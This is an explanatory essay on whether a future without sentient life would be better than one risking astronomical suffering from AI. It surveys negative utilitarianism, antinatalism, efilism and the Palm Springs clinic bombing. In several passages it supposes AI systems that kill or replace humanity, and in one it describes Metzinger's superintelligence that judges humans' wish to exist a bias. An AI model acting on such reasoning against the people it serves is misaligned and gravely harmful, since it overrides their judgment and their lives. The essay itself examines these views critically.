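# Would a future without sentient life be better than one that risks astronomical suffering from AI?

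## What is being compared, and the world destruction argument since the 1950s

Whether a universe with no one in it would be better than one containing vast suffering is a question in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of beings exist. Philosophers have debated it since the 1950s, when they imagined a weapon causing the destruction. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question more pressing because it could end humanity, create enormous numbers of new sentient beings, or do both. A sentient being, whether human, animal or artificial, is one that can feel, and so can suffer or be happy.

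The dispute is partly about whether an empty future, meaning one with no sentient beings of any kind, would be better than some populated one. It is also about whether anyone should try to bring an empty future about. Some moral theories derive the answer about action directly from the answer about value. Others allow that the empty future would be better and that killing everyone to reach it would still be wrong.

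### Extinction and s-risks

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering in Earth's history so far. This definition follows *S-risks* (2017), a talk by Max Daniel of what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. Such an outcome need not involve cruelty. Daniel uses a common example from writing on AI risk, the paperclip maximiser, a very powerful system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might run simulations containing sentient beings to study paperclip production, or create sentient worker programs that learn from pain as people learn not to touch a hot plate. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls these s-risks incidental, and distinguishes them from suffering that intelligent beings inflict on purpose and from suffering that arises in nature without anyone's involvement.

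Human extinction and an s-risk can occur together, separately or not at all. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, gives an example of each combination. All four involve a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests. The system might wipe out humanity and create no suffering afterwards, which is extinction without an s-risk. It might wipe out humanity and then simulate many suffering alien civilisations, which is both. It might fill the universe with severe suffering without causing human extinction, which is an s-risk alone. Or it might keep humans as something like pets, limiting their growth but causing no immense suffering, which is neither.

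If an AI system killed every human and caused no further suffering, the future would still contain sentient life. Animals would remain, the system itself might be sentient, and another civilisation might evolve later.

### One future, four verdicts

A numerical example in David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) shows how far moral views can diverge over the same facts. In the example, some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. The unhappy beings outnumber today's human population by more than a million billion to one, yet there are ten billion happy beings for each of them. To compare this future with an empty one, we can assign the empty one a value of zero.

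Classical utilitarianism holds that the right act yields the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, with the two weighed equally. If each happy being is as happy as each unhappy being is unhappy, they can be counted as +1 and −1. The total is then 10³⁵ − 10²⁵, which is only one part in ten billion less than 10³⁵, so on this view the populated future is enormously better than one without sentient life.

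Strict negative utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, however much happiness is lost. On this view, the 10³⁵ does not count. The populated future contains 10²⁵ units of suffering and the empty future contains none, so the empty future is better. It would still be better if the populated future contained only one unhappy being.

A weighted view lies between these, counting both happiness and suffering but giving suffering *w* times as much weight. The populated future is then worth 10³⁵ − *w* × 10²⁵, which is negative only when *w* exceeds 10¹⁰. Someone who thinks suffering a million times as important as happiness would still prefer the populated future, by 10³⁵ to 10³¹. Althaus and Gloor call *w* a normative exchange rate, and say that a future is worth having, by a person's own values, only if its ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds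 that person's exchange rate. They report that some prominent people had privately put the expected ratio at a million to one, which they thought far too high. The result depends heavily on the assumed amounts of happiness and suffering. If the ratio were ten to one, a weight of eleven would be enough to favour the empty future.

On a lexical threshold view, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. Which future is better then depends on whether any of the 10²⁵ unhappy beings suffers that badly. If one in 10²⁰ of them does, there are 100,000 such lives, and the empty future is better however many happy beings are added. If none does, the view gives no special reason to prefer the empty future, and happiness can be weighed against suffering as usual.

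Writers group strict negative utilitarianism, heavily weighted views and lexical threshold views as suffering-focused ethics because all of them give priority to reducing suffering. They differ on when a future without sentient life would be better, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

### From Hedenius to Smart

The best-known objection to this family is the world destruction argument: negative utilitarianism must be false because it would make it a duty to kill everyone painlessly if one could, which would plainly be wrong. Knutsson (2019) traces the argument to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who published it in 1955 as a problem for his own view. According to Knutsson (2016), Hedenius gave moral weight to happiness and to some things besides well-being, but could not see how any amount of good could counterbalance certain evils. The argument's first target was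 therefore close to a lexical threshold view, not strict negative utilitarianism.

An English version followed three years later in R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page reply to Karl Popper. Popper had proposed, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, that ethics should demand "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Smart imagined a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. The people now alive will certainly suffer somewhat before they die of natural causes. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering, so on the negative principle the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought everyone would regard the act as wicked, and added that ordinary utilitarians can explain why by pointing to the happiness the victims would have had. The same reasoning applies to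 single murders, because the toothache and illness ahead of a man will usually exceed "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back".

Smart saw a gap in the case against Popper. Besides reducing suffering, Popper held two other principles, to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny, and a ruler who blows up the world for its own good seems tyrannical. Smart replied that tyranny is bad because of the misery it leads to in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer that misery if the world were destroyed. He added that if the principles do conflict, anyone who takes reducing suffering seriously should let it override the others. This last step is weak, because a person who holds several basic principles has not agreed that one of them always takes priority, and Popper never claimed to be a utilitarian.

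Smart's example also contains a slip. His weapon destroys the human race, but he describes the "benevolent world-exploder" as a saviour of the animals too. Killing all humans would leave the animals alive and still able to suffer.

### Ord's essay and the replies

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord revived the argument in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). He wrote the essay for friends in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some of these friends had begun to call themselves negative utilitarians. The essay repeats Smart's objection and then argues against each form of the view separately.

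Ord challenges the form of negative utilitarianism on which only suffering counts by imagining a utopia without suffering that is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes. A strict negative utilitarian is indifferent to the loss. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022) objects that words such as "threat" and "loss" imply harm, although nobody in the poorer world is troubled by anything. It suggests imagining that no world exists yet, and that one must choose whether to create the blissful people or the merely untroubled ones. This correction is fair and weakens the example, but a strict negative utilitarian would still be indifferent about which world to create, and many people will find that hard to accept.

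Ord argues against lexical thresholds using a long series of pains that runs from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If a million people suffering at one level is only finitely many times as bad as a million suffering at the level below, then agony is only finitely many times as bad as pinpricks. Some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick. So, unless badness jumps suddenly between two neighboring levels, enough happiness can outweigh agony too.

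Knutsson replies that the boundary can be vague, just as some people are bald and others are not, though no single hair makes the difference. A defender also doesn't have to call any suffering "infinitely" worse. It is enough to hold that no number of the milder pains would be as bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that Ord assumes real numbers can represent all value and that these values add up, which a lexical view denies. These replies make the view easier to accept, but a defender must still deny, at some step from agony down to pinpricks, that enough of the milder pains would be as bad as the more severe one, even if it is indeterminate which step. Otherwise, enough pinpricks would be as bad as agony.

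Knutsson also mentions a version that involves no special level of pain but caps the value of happiness. If all possible happiness is worth at most one million units, it can never make up for suffering worth minus two million. On this view, the difference between 10³⁵ and 10⁴⁵ happy beings might hardly matter.

The argument Ord considers most important applies to every form of the view. It is that people accept some suffering for the sake of happiness and are better off for it. If everyone wanted to accept five units of suffering to gain ten of happiness, a theory that gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness would forbid a trade that benefits all of them. Knutsson answers that Ord's everyday cases, such as going to the gym or sprinting for a bus, may involve no real suffering, or may prevent more of it later. This reply works for the gym, but it helps less with the five-for-ten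 trade, which by stipulation exchanges real suffering for happiness.

### How plausible premises lead to a lexical threshold

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) shows that lexical threshold views follow from principles that many people accept for other reasons, so they need not be a retreat made only after strict negative utilitarianism has failed. One premise is that some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that fall only just short of being worth living. Another is that adding happy people makes the world worse if one also adds enough people whose lives are not worth living, even if those lives are only mildly bad. The remaining premises are structural ones, namely that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice do not alter the ranking.

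The proof first extends the premise about many tortured lives to a single one, showing that it is worse than any number of mildly bad lives. If one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of mildly bad lives, then two would be no worse than 2*k*, three no worse than 3*k*, and so on without limit, which contradicts the premise. Next, for any happy population, adding it together with enough mildly bad lives would make the world worse. One tortured life is worse than all those mildly bad lives, so adding the happy population together with one tortured life also makes the world worse.

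Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion and considers its apparent support for extinction its greatest drawback. Dropping the assumption that all populations are comparable helps little. The threshold may then be a number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, but one estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10²⁸, and ten billion is only one in a billion billion of them. A more promising way to avoid the conclusion is to hold that the best lives contain goods so important that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them.

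He also gives two reasons why the objection from extinction has less force here than against strict negative utilitarianism. First, the threshold might lie at suffering so extreme that nobody can be confident anyone will ever experience it. Second, a lexical threshold view of this kind only ranks outcomes and does not prescribe actions, so there may be strong reasons to preserve humanity that have nothing to do with the ranking.

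### Knutsson's parity claim

Strict negative utilitarianism has no such gap between ranking and action. Knutsson defends it instead by arguing that its usual rival, traditional or classical utilitarianism, is open to the same kind of objection. On his negative criterion, an act is right if and only if no other available act would leave a smaller total of negative well-being. On the traditional criterion, an act is right if and only if no alternative would leave a greater total of positive minus negative well-being. He then collects five "elimination arguments", two against the negative theory and three against the traditional one.

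| Argument | What someone could do | Theory on which it would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Painlessly kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | Painlessly kill everyone in a paradise that would otherwise contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Painlessly kill everyone when future suffering would exceed future happiness | Traditional |
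| Suboptimal Earth | Kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings, perhaps sentient machines, whose existence makes the total slightly greater | Traditional |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Kill everyone in a paradise without suffering and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total | Traditional |

Knutsson's argument relies mainly on replacement cases. Dale Jamieson noted in 1984 that many philosophers rejected total utilitarianism partly because it seems to permit killing everyone and substituting equally happy people. According to Knutsson, academic authors then almost forgot this objection but kept citing the world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism. He argues that elimination arguments are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism, so they give no reason to prefer it to negative utilitarianism.

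A traditional utilitarian might answer that killing everyone is right only in special circumstances. The same is true under negative utilitarianism, and the two sets of circumstances only partly overlap. Suppose that the present population would have 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and that its replacements would have 200 and 50. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 80 to 150, so traditional utilitarianism favours killing and replacing the present population. Negative utilitarianism forbids it because suffering would rise from 20 to 50.

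Knutsson goes further and finds the traditional theory's implications more objectionable. He argues that killing to prevent something worse is sometimes acceptable, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but that killing to make room for happier beings can't be justified this way. These examples support his case less than he suggests. The vet spares the animal its own pain and the officer stops the person causing the danger, but most of the people Smart's ruler would kill are neither in agony nor a threat to anybody.

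Perhaps, then, killing everyone would never be the best option in practice, since there are reasons to doubt that extinction would reduce suffering. For the traditional theory, Knutsson considers an AI system with roughly utilitarian values that uses humans, or the resources they live on, to create happy beings more efficiently. A careful and peaceful approach to AI is plausibly better by traditional standards, since a failed attempt at this could forfeit vast happiness or create vast suffering. But he sees no reason to think that the traditional theory is clearly safer, and he holds that those who claim it is must show it.

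Utilitarians often offer another defence, distinguishing the test of a right act from the method of choosing one. Indirect utilitarianism keeps the criterion but advises people to follow good rules and develop good dispositions, since people who calculate in each case tend to do worse. On this view, a decent utilitarian would be unable to kill everyone. Knutsson argues that this rescues neither theory. The killing would still meet the criterion in the cases described, whether or not a well-trained person could do it. The best dispositions also vary from person to person, and for some president or dictator they might include readiness to kill when enough is at stake. If utilitarians may calculate in exceptional cases, the fate of all sentient life is surely one. Negative utilitarians can also use this defence, however well it works.

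Some utilitarians distrust the intuition because they think evolution gave people a reluctance to kill at close range that doesn't reflect anything morally important. In an appendix to the manuscript version, Knutsson (2017) reports finding no argument that this evolutionary explanation undermines one theory's elimination cases more than the other's.

### How far the parity claim reaches

The argument is strong against its intended opponent, someone who rejects negative utilitarianism because it could require killing everyone and then adopts classical utilitarianism, which could require the same. Replacement is right only when nothing better is available, and letting the old population live beside the new one would often produce a greater total. But existing people use resources. If those resources would support slightly happier beings, then under the traditional criterion even that small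 gain counts in favor of replacement, and existing people have no claim to weigh against it.

The argument is less persuasive to someone who objects to the emptiness as well as to the killing. Replacement leaves a world full of happy beings, whereas Smart's weapon is meant to leave no one. Smart mentioned lost happiness when he explained why using the weapon would be wicked, and Ord gives the positive value of human life as the reason most people want humanity to continue. Knutsson deliberately focuses on the act of killing, and argues only briefly for his own belief that positive well-being does not exist. A classical utilitarian can therefore concede parity about killing and still hold that a future of 10³⁵ happy and 10²⁵ unhappy beings is far better than an empty one.

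Showing that a rival theory has the same problem also doesn't answer someone who rejects both theories because they permit killing. If people have a right not to be killed for the sake of a better total, Elimination and Suboptimal Earth are counterexamples to theories that make the same mistake.

But a person who believes in such rights can still think that suffering matters more than happiness, or even that an empty future would be better. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that philosophers have often combined an asymmetry between suffering and happiness with other values that would forbid destroying the world. In the New Statesman (2021), the philosopher Roger Crisp quotes Bernard Williams's remark that if people grasped the world's suffering and acted on it, "surely we would annihilate the planet, if we could". Crisp himself concludes only that extinction might be good, and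 that people should therefore think harder about its value.

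## Antinatalism and efilism since 2006, and the fear of violent action

Before Crisp's article, David Benatar, a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, had given a firmer answer in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argued that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that people should stop having children, and that the extinction of humans and other sentient species would be an improvement. He is the best-known defender of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong, or always a harm, to bring people or other sentient beings into existence.

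Unlike strict negative utilitarians, Benatar counts happiness as good for the people who have it, but he denies that its absence is bad when nobody exists to miss it.

### The asymmetry between pain and pleasure

The argument starts from four claims:

1. It is bad when pain is present.
2. It is good when pleasure is present.
3. It is good when pain is absent, even if nobody exists to enjoy the relief.
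4. It is not bad when pleasure is absent, unless its absence deprives someone.

Benatar then compares a world in which some person, X, exists with a world in which X never does.

| | X exists | X never exists | Better in this respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good | Never existing |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad | Neither |

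The entries for the world without X are comparative. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), Benatar explains to his critics that, judged by X's own interests, absent pain is better than the pain X would have felt, while absent pleasure is no worse than the pleasure X would have had. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing, and existing has none over never existing, so existing is worse for X however much pleasure X's life contains. The one exception is a life with no pain, which Benatar regards as neither a harm nor a benefit.

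The philosopher David Boonin tested Benatar's view with a Lucky Child who will have a million units of pleasure and 100 of pain. Most people would say the parents do this child no harm. Benatar answers that the child is lucky compared with other children, but not lucky enough.

Benatar's argument depends almost entirely on his claim about absent pleasure, which he defends as the best explanation of four common judgments. People think there is a duty not to create miserable children, but no duty to create happy ones. They find it odd to have a child for that child's sake, but not odd to avoid having one for that child's sake. Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they created the child, but nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that they didn't. And people feel sad about those suffering far away, but not about the absence of happy people on uninhabited planets.

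Boonin's rival explanation is that, other things being equal, it is wrong to choose an option that makes things worse for someone who actually exists as a result. This counts against creating a miserable child, but not against declining to create a happy one, since that child would never exist. Benatar accepts that this accounts for the judgment about duties but says it can't account for the other three, which concern what is good or regrettable. He is right about that, but the four judgments need not share one explanation, since sadness, for instance, may simply require someone to be sad for.

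Benatar's reply to another critic, Skott Brill, revealed a deeper disagreement. "Pleasure is intrinsically good" can mean that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure, or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. Benatar accepts only the first meaning. He imagines "shmersons", who don't exist but would greatly enjoy putting their fingers in their ears if they did, and finds it bizarre to think the world is worse for lacking them. A classical utilitarian has to say that the world is at least slightly worse without them. Whether the 10³⁵ happy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example count in favour of a populated future depends on the same choice of meaning.

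### The argument from the quality of life

The asymmetry shows that a life whose only pain is a pinprick is a harm, but not that the harm is worth worrying about. Benatar argues separately that the harm is large. He says people overlook much of what is bad in their own lives because they remember pleasant events more readily, adapt to misfortunes, and compare themselves with others who have the same troubles. He cites a report that more than 116 million Americans have pain lasting weeks to years, a figure that excludes children, soldiers, prisoners and people in long-term care.

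Saul Smilansky objected that people report more happiness in countries where conditions are better, which suggests that their reports track something real. Benatar replied that everyone might overestimate by a similar amount, in which case reports would still rise with conditions. That is possible, but the evidence of bias shows only that people overestimate, not by how much, and a life that seems good to the person living it would be bad only if the overestimate were large. Benatar also measures lives against perfection. Lives fall far short of that standard, which shows that they could be much better but not that they contain more bad than good.

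A more modest version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Even if most lives are good, any new child might suffer terribly, and the parents take that risk for someone who can't consent. Benatar compares this to Russian roulette with a gun that is fully loaded if the asymmetry holds and still partly loaded if it fails. Someone who gives happiness independent weight can reply that the risk is sometimes worth taking, but must then say how great a chance of a good life would justify a small chance of an appalling one.

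### Dying out and being killed

Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction", in which a species is killed off, from "dying-extinction", in which its members live out their lives and nobody replaces them. He favours only dying-extinction for humanity, because killing cuts lives short, which is usually bad for the victims, and is wrong when a person does it without proper justification.

This depends on a distinction between lives worth starting and lives worth continuing. Those who already exist have an interest in continuing to live, while those who don't yet exist have no interest in coming into existence. Benatar thinks a missing limb could be a reason not to start a life, though it would plainly be no reason to end one. Bad enough suffering can outweigh the interest in continuing to live, but not just any harm can.

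Dying out would itself harm the last people, who would see their hopes for the future come to nothing and have no younger generation to grow food, run hospitals or bury the dead. Benatar responds that some generation will face this whenever humanity ends, and that delay only adds the harms of all the generations in between. If every couple has three children, for example, one pair will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations. He allows that a few more births might be justified to phase humanity out gradually and leave fewer people in the final generation, but he is unsure whether this would reduce total harm.

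He sees nothing to regret about the world afterwards, because nobody would exist to miss the pleasures of life. To those who would mourn the loss of moral agents or diversity, he replies that people value such things partly out of self-importance, and asks whether a world is better for having six-legged animals, and better still with seven-legged ones. Even if these things have some value, he doubts that it could outweigh the suffering in human life. This last reply depends on his bleak estimate of the quality of life, and someone who rejects both that estimate and the asymmetry will still find much to regret.

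McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett argue in *Better No Longer to Be* that Benatar's premises for antinatalism also lead to promortalism, the view that it is generally better to be dead than to go on living. Benatar answers that the inference needs an extra premise, the Epicurean doctrine that death does not harm the person who dies. Few people accept that doctrine, and if it were true, everyone would have to admit that killing does not harm its victims.

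This is a good defence of the asymmetry, since a dead person, unlike someone who never existed, has lost the pleasures that continued life would have brought. It is less effective for the quality-of-life argument, because losing years that held far more bad than good would not be much of a deprivation. Benatar responds that a life can be worse than the person living it believes and still be well worth continuing, and that the worst of it may be long past or far off. That position is consistent, but it is in tension with his claim that even the best lives are very bad.

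### Mogensen's reply

Many philosophers accept a weaker asymmetry about populations, on which adding miserable lives makes the world worse but adding happy lives does not make it better. Nils Holtug argued that even this favours extinction, because any large future population will include some miserable people, whose misery counts against creating it, while the happiness of everyone else does not count in its favour. In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) replies that both Holtug and Benatar misunderstand what it means for adding good lives to be neutral.

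Defenders of neutrality say that adding a good life makes a world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good, so the worlds with and without that life are incommensurable. Suppose instead that adding a good life left the world exactly as good. If one person existed with a welfare of 5, adding a second person at either 5 or 6 would produce a world exactly as good as the original. The two larger worlds would then be equally good, even though the one with the second person at 6 is better for that person and worse for nobody.

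This kind of neutrality can cancel out something bad, as three possible worlds show. The numbers represent lifetime welfare, and a negative number means a life not worth living.

| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Mixed is plausibly better than Modest, because the third person gains more than the second loses. Neutrality implies that Small is not better than Modest, because Modest only adds lives worth living. If Small were better than Mixed, it would also be better than Modest, which contradicts neutrality. So Small is not better than Mixed, even though Mixed contains a miserable life. Holtug assumed that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad, but anyone who accepts the population asymmetry has reason to reject this.

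Mogensen applies the same reasoning within one life. Suppose Davina could live for two periods, with a welfare of 1 in each. Her life would contain no suffering, and Benatar says such a life is no worse than never existing. A life with 5 in the first period and −1 in the second seems better for her. If so, never existing cannot be better for her than this second life, even though it contains some suffering, so coming into existence is not always a harm. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, likewise accepts the asymmetry but rejects the conclusion Benatar draws from it.

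Benatar could reply that 5 and −1 is not better than 1 and 1 when choosing which life to create. He suggests elsewhere that people may balance harms against benefits within an existing life, but should give priority to avoiding harm when creating one. But it is hard to believe that a parent should choose the duller life for Davina to spare her one mildly bad period, so Mogensen's objection to the word "always" seems right.

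If the second person in Mixed had a welfare of −100, Mixed would no longer be plausibly better than Modest, and the proof could not begin. The reply therefore counters the claim that any suffering at all makes an empty world better, but it does not apply where the suffering is too great for the accompanying happiness to compensate. Someone with a lexical threshold view would reject the trade-off for any suffering above the threshold. The reply also does not show that the populated world is better, because Small and Mixed may be incommensurable, in which case there would be no reason to prefer either.

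### Going extinct and being extinct

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Émile Torres asked whether it would be bad if a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, killed everyone. Torres distinguished going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the condition that follows. The process includes the suffering, fear and early deaths of eight billion people, and the condition includes the absence of the happiness, achievements and misery that later generations would have had.

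Torres concludes that nearly everyone, including most people who favour human extinction, would agree that the mass murder of everyone on Earth would be extremely bad. Benatar can condemn an AI system that kills everyone as strongly as a classical utilitarian can, while disagreeing about whether humanity's absence afterwards is a further loss. So opposition to the killing is not evidence that someone values humanity's continuation.

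Strict negative utilitarians are the exception to this agreement. They object to the process only because of the suffering it involves, which Smart's weapon would remove. If death itself harms or wrongs the victim, as Benatar and most other people believe, making it painless is not enough to justify killing.

### From antinatalism to efilism

Benatar's reasoning applies to every sentient being, but people can stop only their own reproduction and that of the animals they breed. If humans died out in the way he recommends, wild animals would therefore continue to live and suffer.

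Efilism, an online offshoot of antinatalism, holds that all sentient life should end. It grew out of the YouTube videos of Gary Mosher, an American who posts as Inmendham, and its name is "life" spelled backwards with "-ism" added. Mosher describes life as a cycle of consumption, reproduction, cannibalism and addiction, in which creatures are driven by needs they never chose. Efilists often discuss a "big red button" that would end all sentient life at once. The button is much like Smart's weapon, but many efilists say they would use it. As early as 1892, the French animal rights activist Marie Huot told an interviewer that she would blow up the universe, and herself with it, if she had the means.

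Most antinatalists reject this step. Benatar has called it hubris, since the human record gives little reason to think that people greatly reduce suffering. The Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry asked him about a smaller case, in which the last human is dying and has a healthy guinea pig, Marzipan, who will live normally for a while and then suffer without care. Häyry asked whether the owner should painlessly kill her before that happens. Benatar said that killing her would be right if she were already suffering unspeakably, but he hesitated to cut short the good period she still had. An efilist would see much less reason to hesitate.

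Other antinatalists don't rely on Benatar's premises. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, find the argument from the poor quality of all life unconvincing and the asymmetry incomprehensible. They object instead that parents can give life a near-universal meaning only by instilling the value of reproduction in children too young to judge it. They accept that humanity would die out if everyone agreed with them, but defend extinction only if it is voluntary.

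### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people. OPB's *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* (2025) named the suspect as Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, whom investigators believed to be the only person killed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that all the clinic's embryos survived.

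Before the bombing, Bartkus had posted writings online that expressed a belief that the world should not be populated. According to NewsNation's *Authorities say suspect in California fertility clinic bombing left behind ‘anti-pro-life’ writings*, officials thought the writings indicated antinatalist views. The FBI treated the bombing as terrorism, and its Los Angeles chief spoke of the suspect's "nihilistic ideations", a description that fits many states of mind. According to press reports at the time, moderators of Reddit's antinatalism forum condemned the attack, and Reddit closed its forum for efilists.

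In June, the U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrest of a second man, aged 32, accused of helping the bomber (*Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, 2025). The department noted that a criminal complaint is only an allegation. The man died in federal custody later that month, before any trial.

Benatar, advocates of voluntary extinction and efilists all believe that the world should not be populated, so that belief alone can't show which of them, if any, influenced Bartkus. It also doesn't explain the attack. Benatar's reasons for ending procreation are reasons to persuade people not to have children, and his account of killing counts against harming anyone already alive. Even someone who cared only about reducing suffering would find little to defend in an attack that injured four people and distressed their families and a clinic's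 patients.

### Philosophy as a source of risk

Philosophers had worried about such cases long before 2025. In *The End of the World* (1996), John Leslie listed "risks from philosophy" among threats to human survival, alongside nuclear war and disease. These risks included negative utilitarianism and the pessimism of Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher who thought that life was mostly suffering. Leslie worried that people who believed the world would be better empty might help bring that about, or at least do little to prevent it.

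Even a rare belief can be dangerous if one person can act on it alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called a general version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each carry out an act and judge separately whether it would do good, it happens if even one of them decides in its favour, so the decision falls to whoever overrates it most. If an act is harmful and each of 100 people has a 1% chance of mistakenly approving it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten people, it is about 10%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but people who read the same websites may well make the same ones.

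The unilateralist's curse arises even when everyone has good intentions and wants the same thing. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore advise people to give weight to the judgment of others who could have acted and chose not to. Someone convinced that ending the world would be a kindness has strong reason to suspect a mistake, because nearly everyone else refuses to do it. But the advice works best on people who doubt themselves, and someone certain enough to attack strangers may not have such doubts.

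A single bombing is poor evidence about how often pessimistic ethics leads to violence. Estimating that would require knowing how many people hold such views, how many of them become violent, and how many would have become violent anyway. A person who is already angry or despairing may adopt a philosophy that seems to justify what he wants to do, in which case the belief influences what he attacks but isn't the main cause of the violence. The attack also isn't evidence about whether Benatar's premises are true, just as a murder by a utilitarian wouldn't refute utilitarianism.

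The bombing shows that a person can hold antinatalist beliefs and still turn to violence, whatever leading antinatalists say about killing. Writers who argue that an empty world would be better therefore have reason to explain in the same place why this would not justify killing anyone. Some readers will not reach a later chapter on the subject.

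## Why suffering-focused researchers concerned with AI do not aim for extinction

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that becomes an antinatalist because it understands human values better than people do. He offers this as a thought experiment, without estimating its likelihood, to ask how people would argue against a machine that is kind, better at ethics than they are, and convinced that their descendants should never exist. Suffering-focused researchers who work on AI face a similar question about their own views, and they generally reject extinction as a goal.

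### Metzinger's premises

The superintelligence reasons from five premises:

1. It surpasses people in every field, including moral reasoning, and they accept it as an authority.
2. It is benevolent and fully respects the interests and values that people gave it.
3. Sentient creatures on Earth suffer far more than they realise, and their lives almost never reach a positive or even neutral balance.
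4. Suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, so minimising suffering matters more than maximising happiness.
5. Nobody can suffer from their own non-existence.

In a thought experiment by Thomas Metzinger, a benevolent superintelligence concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. It believes people can't see this because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, an evolved tendency to do almost anything to prolong one's own existence.

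The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that nearly every life contains more bad than good. If that is true, a classical utilitarian would also prefer that such lives never begin. Benatar's asymmetry doesn't need this premise, because it implies that even a mostly happy life is a harm.

Metzinger believes that existence bias is real and calls it our deepest cognitive bias, but he does not claim that the third premise is true. He says it might be false, or that people might make it false through meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology. In a variant he calls Scenario 2, the superintelligence helps people redesign their brains so that their lives go well. He also does not suppose that there are moral facts for the system to discover, since it only works out what follows from values people already have. He leaves open how the system would act on its conclusion, but predicts that humanity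 would immediately declare war on the system.

### Gloor's reply

Before an AI system can answer ethical questions, its makers have to decide what counts as answering them. Gloor argues in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* that Metzinger's scenario leaves this decision out. If the system learned people's values from their choices, it could never conclude that their wish to live was a bias, because people nearly always choose to go on living. If it instead worked out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, its makers would have to choose among many ways to resolve a person's inconsistencies. An antinatalist verdict would depend partly on which way they chose, and people who still rejected the verdict after hearing the arguments could reasonably say that the makers had built the system wrongly.

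This is a good objection to the machine's authority, and Metzinger, who also denies that there are moral facts, can say little in reply. But it doesn't show that the third premise is false. People could also refuse in advance to let any system classify their wish to live as a bias, but this would protect the wish from criticism, a drawback Gloor recognises.

He then proposes three conditions for a good future with advanced AI. It should have the broadest possible support, contain comparatively little suffering, and include safeguards against catastrophic failure. He says the first condition most probably rules out universal antinatalism, while Scenario 2 could satisfy the first two. He deliberately asks for little suffering rather than none, because he thinks it would be extremely uncooperative for others to object if some people's utopia includes rock climbing, with its moments of fear and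 aching muscles. A strict negative utilitarian can accept this as a compromise without considering it ideal.

### A ban on creating conscious machines

In his 2021 paper *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger called for a global ban, initially until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He fears that conscious machines could multiply suffering as the evolution of animals once did. On his account, a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, experiences negative states as its own, and cannot recognise those states as mere representations. If so, engineers could prevent suffering by reliably preventing any one of these conditions, and a ban would give researchers time to find out how.

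The proposal is a sort of temporary antinatalism for machines, which would stop new sufferers from coming into existence without harming anyone alive. It would also delay happy artificial minds, but a few decades are a small loss in a future that might last millions of years, so even a classical utilitarian could accept it. The proposal is hard to apply because scientists have no accepted theory of consciousness, so they can't say with any confidence which research to stop.

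### What human extinction would leave behind

Many of the practical reasons against seeking extinction come from Brian Tomasik, a co-founder of the Center on Long-Term Risk. Yet in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a chance of about 70% that humans or their successors would cause more suffering than they prevent if they colonised space. The estimate does not account for happiness.

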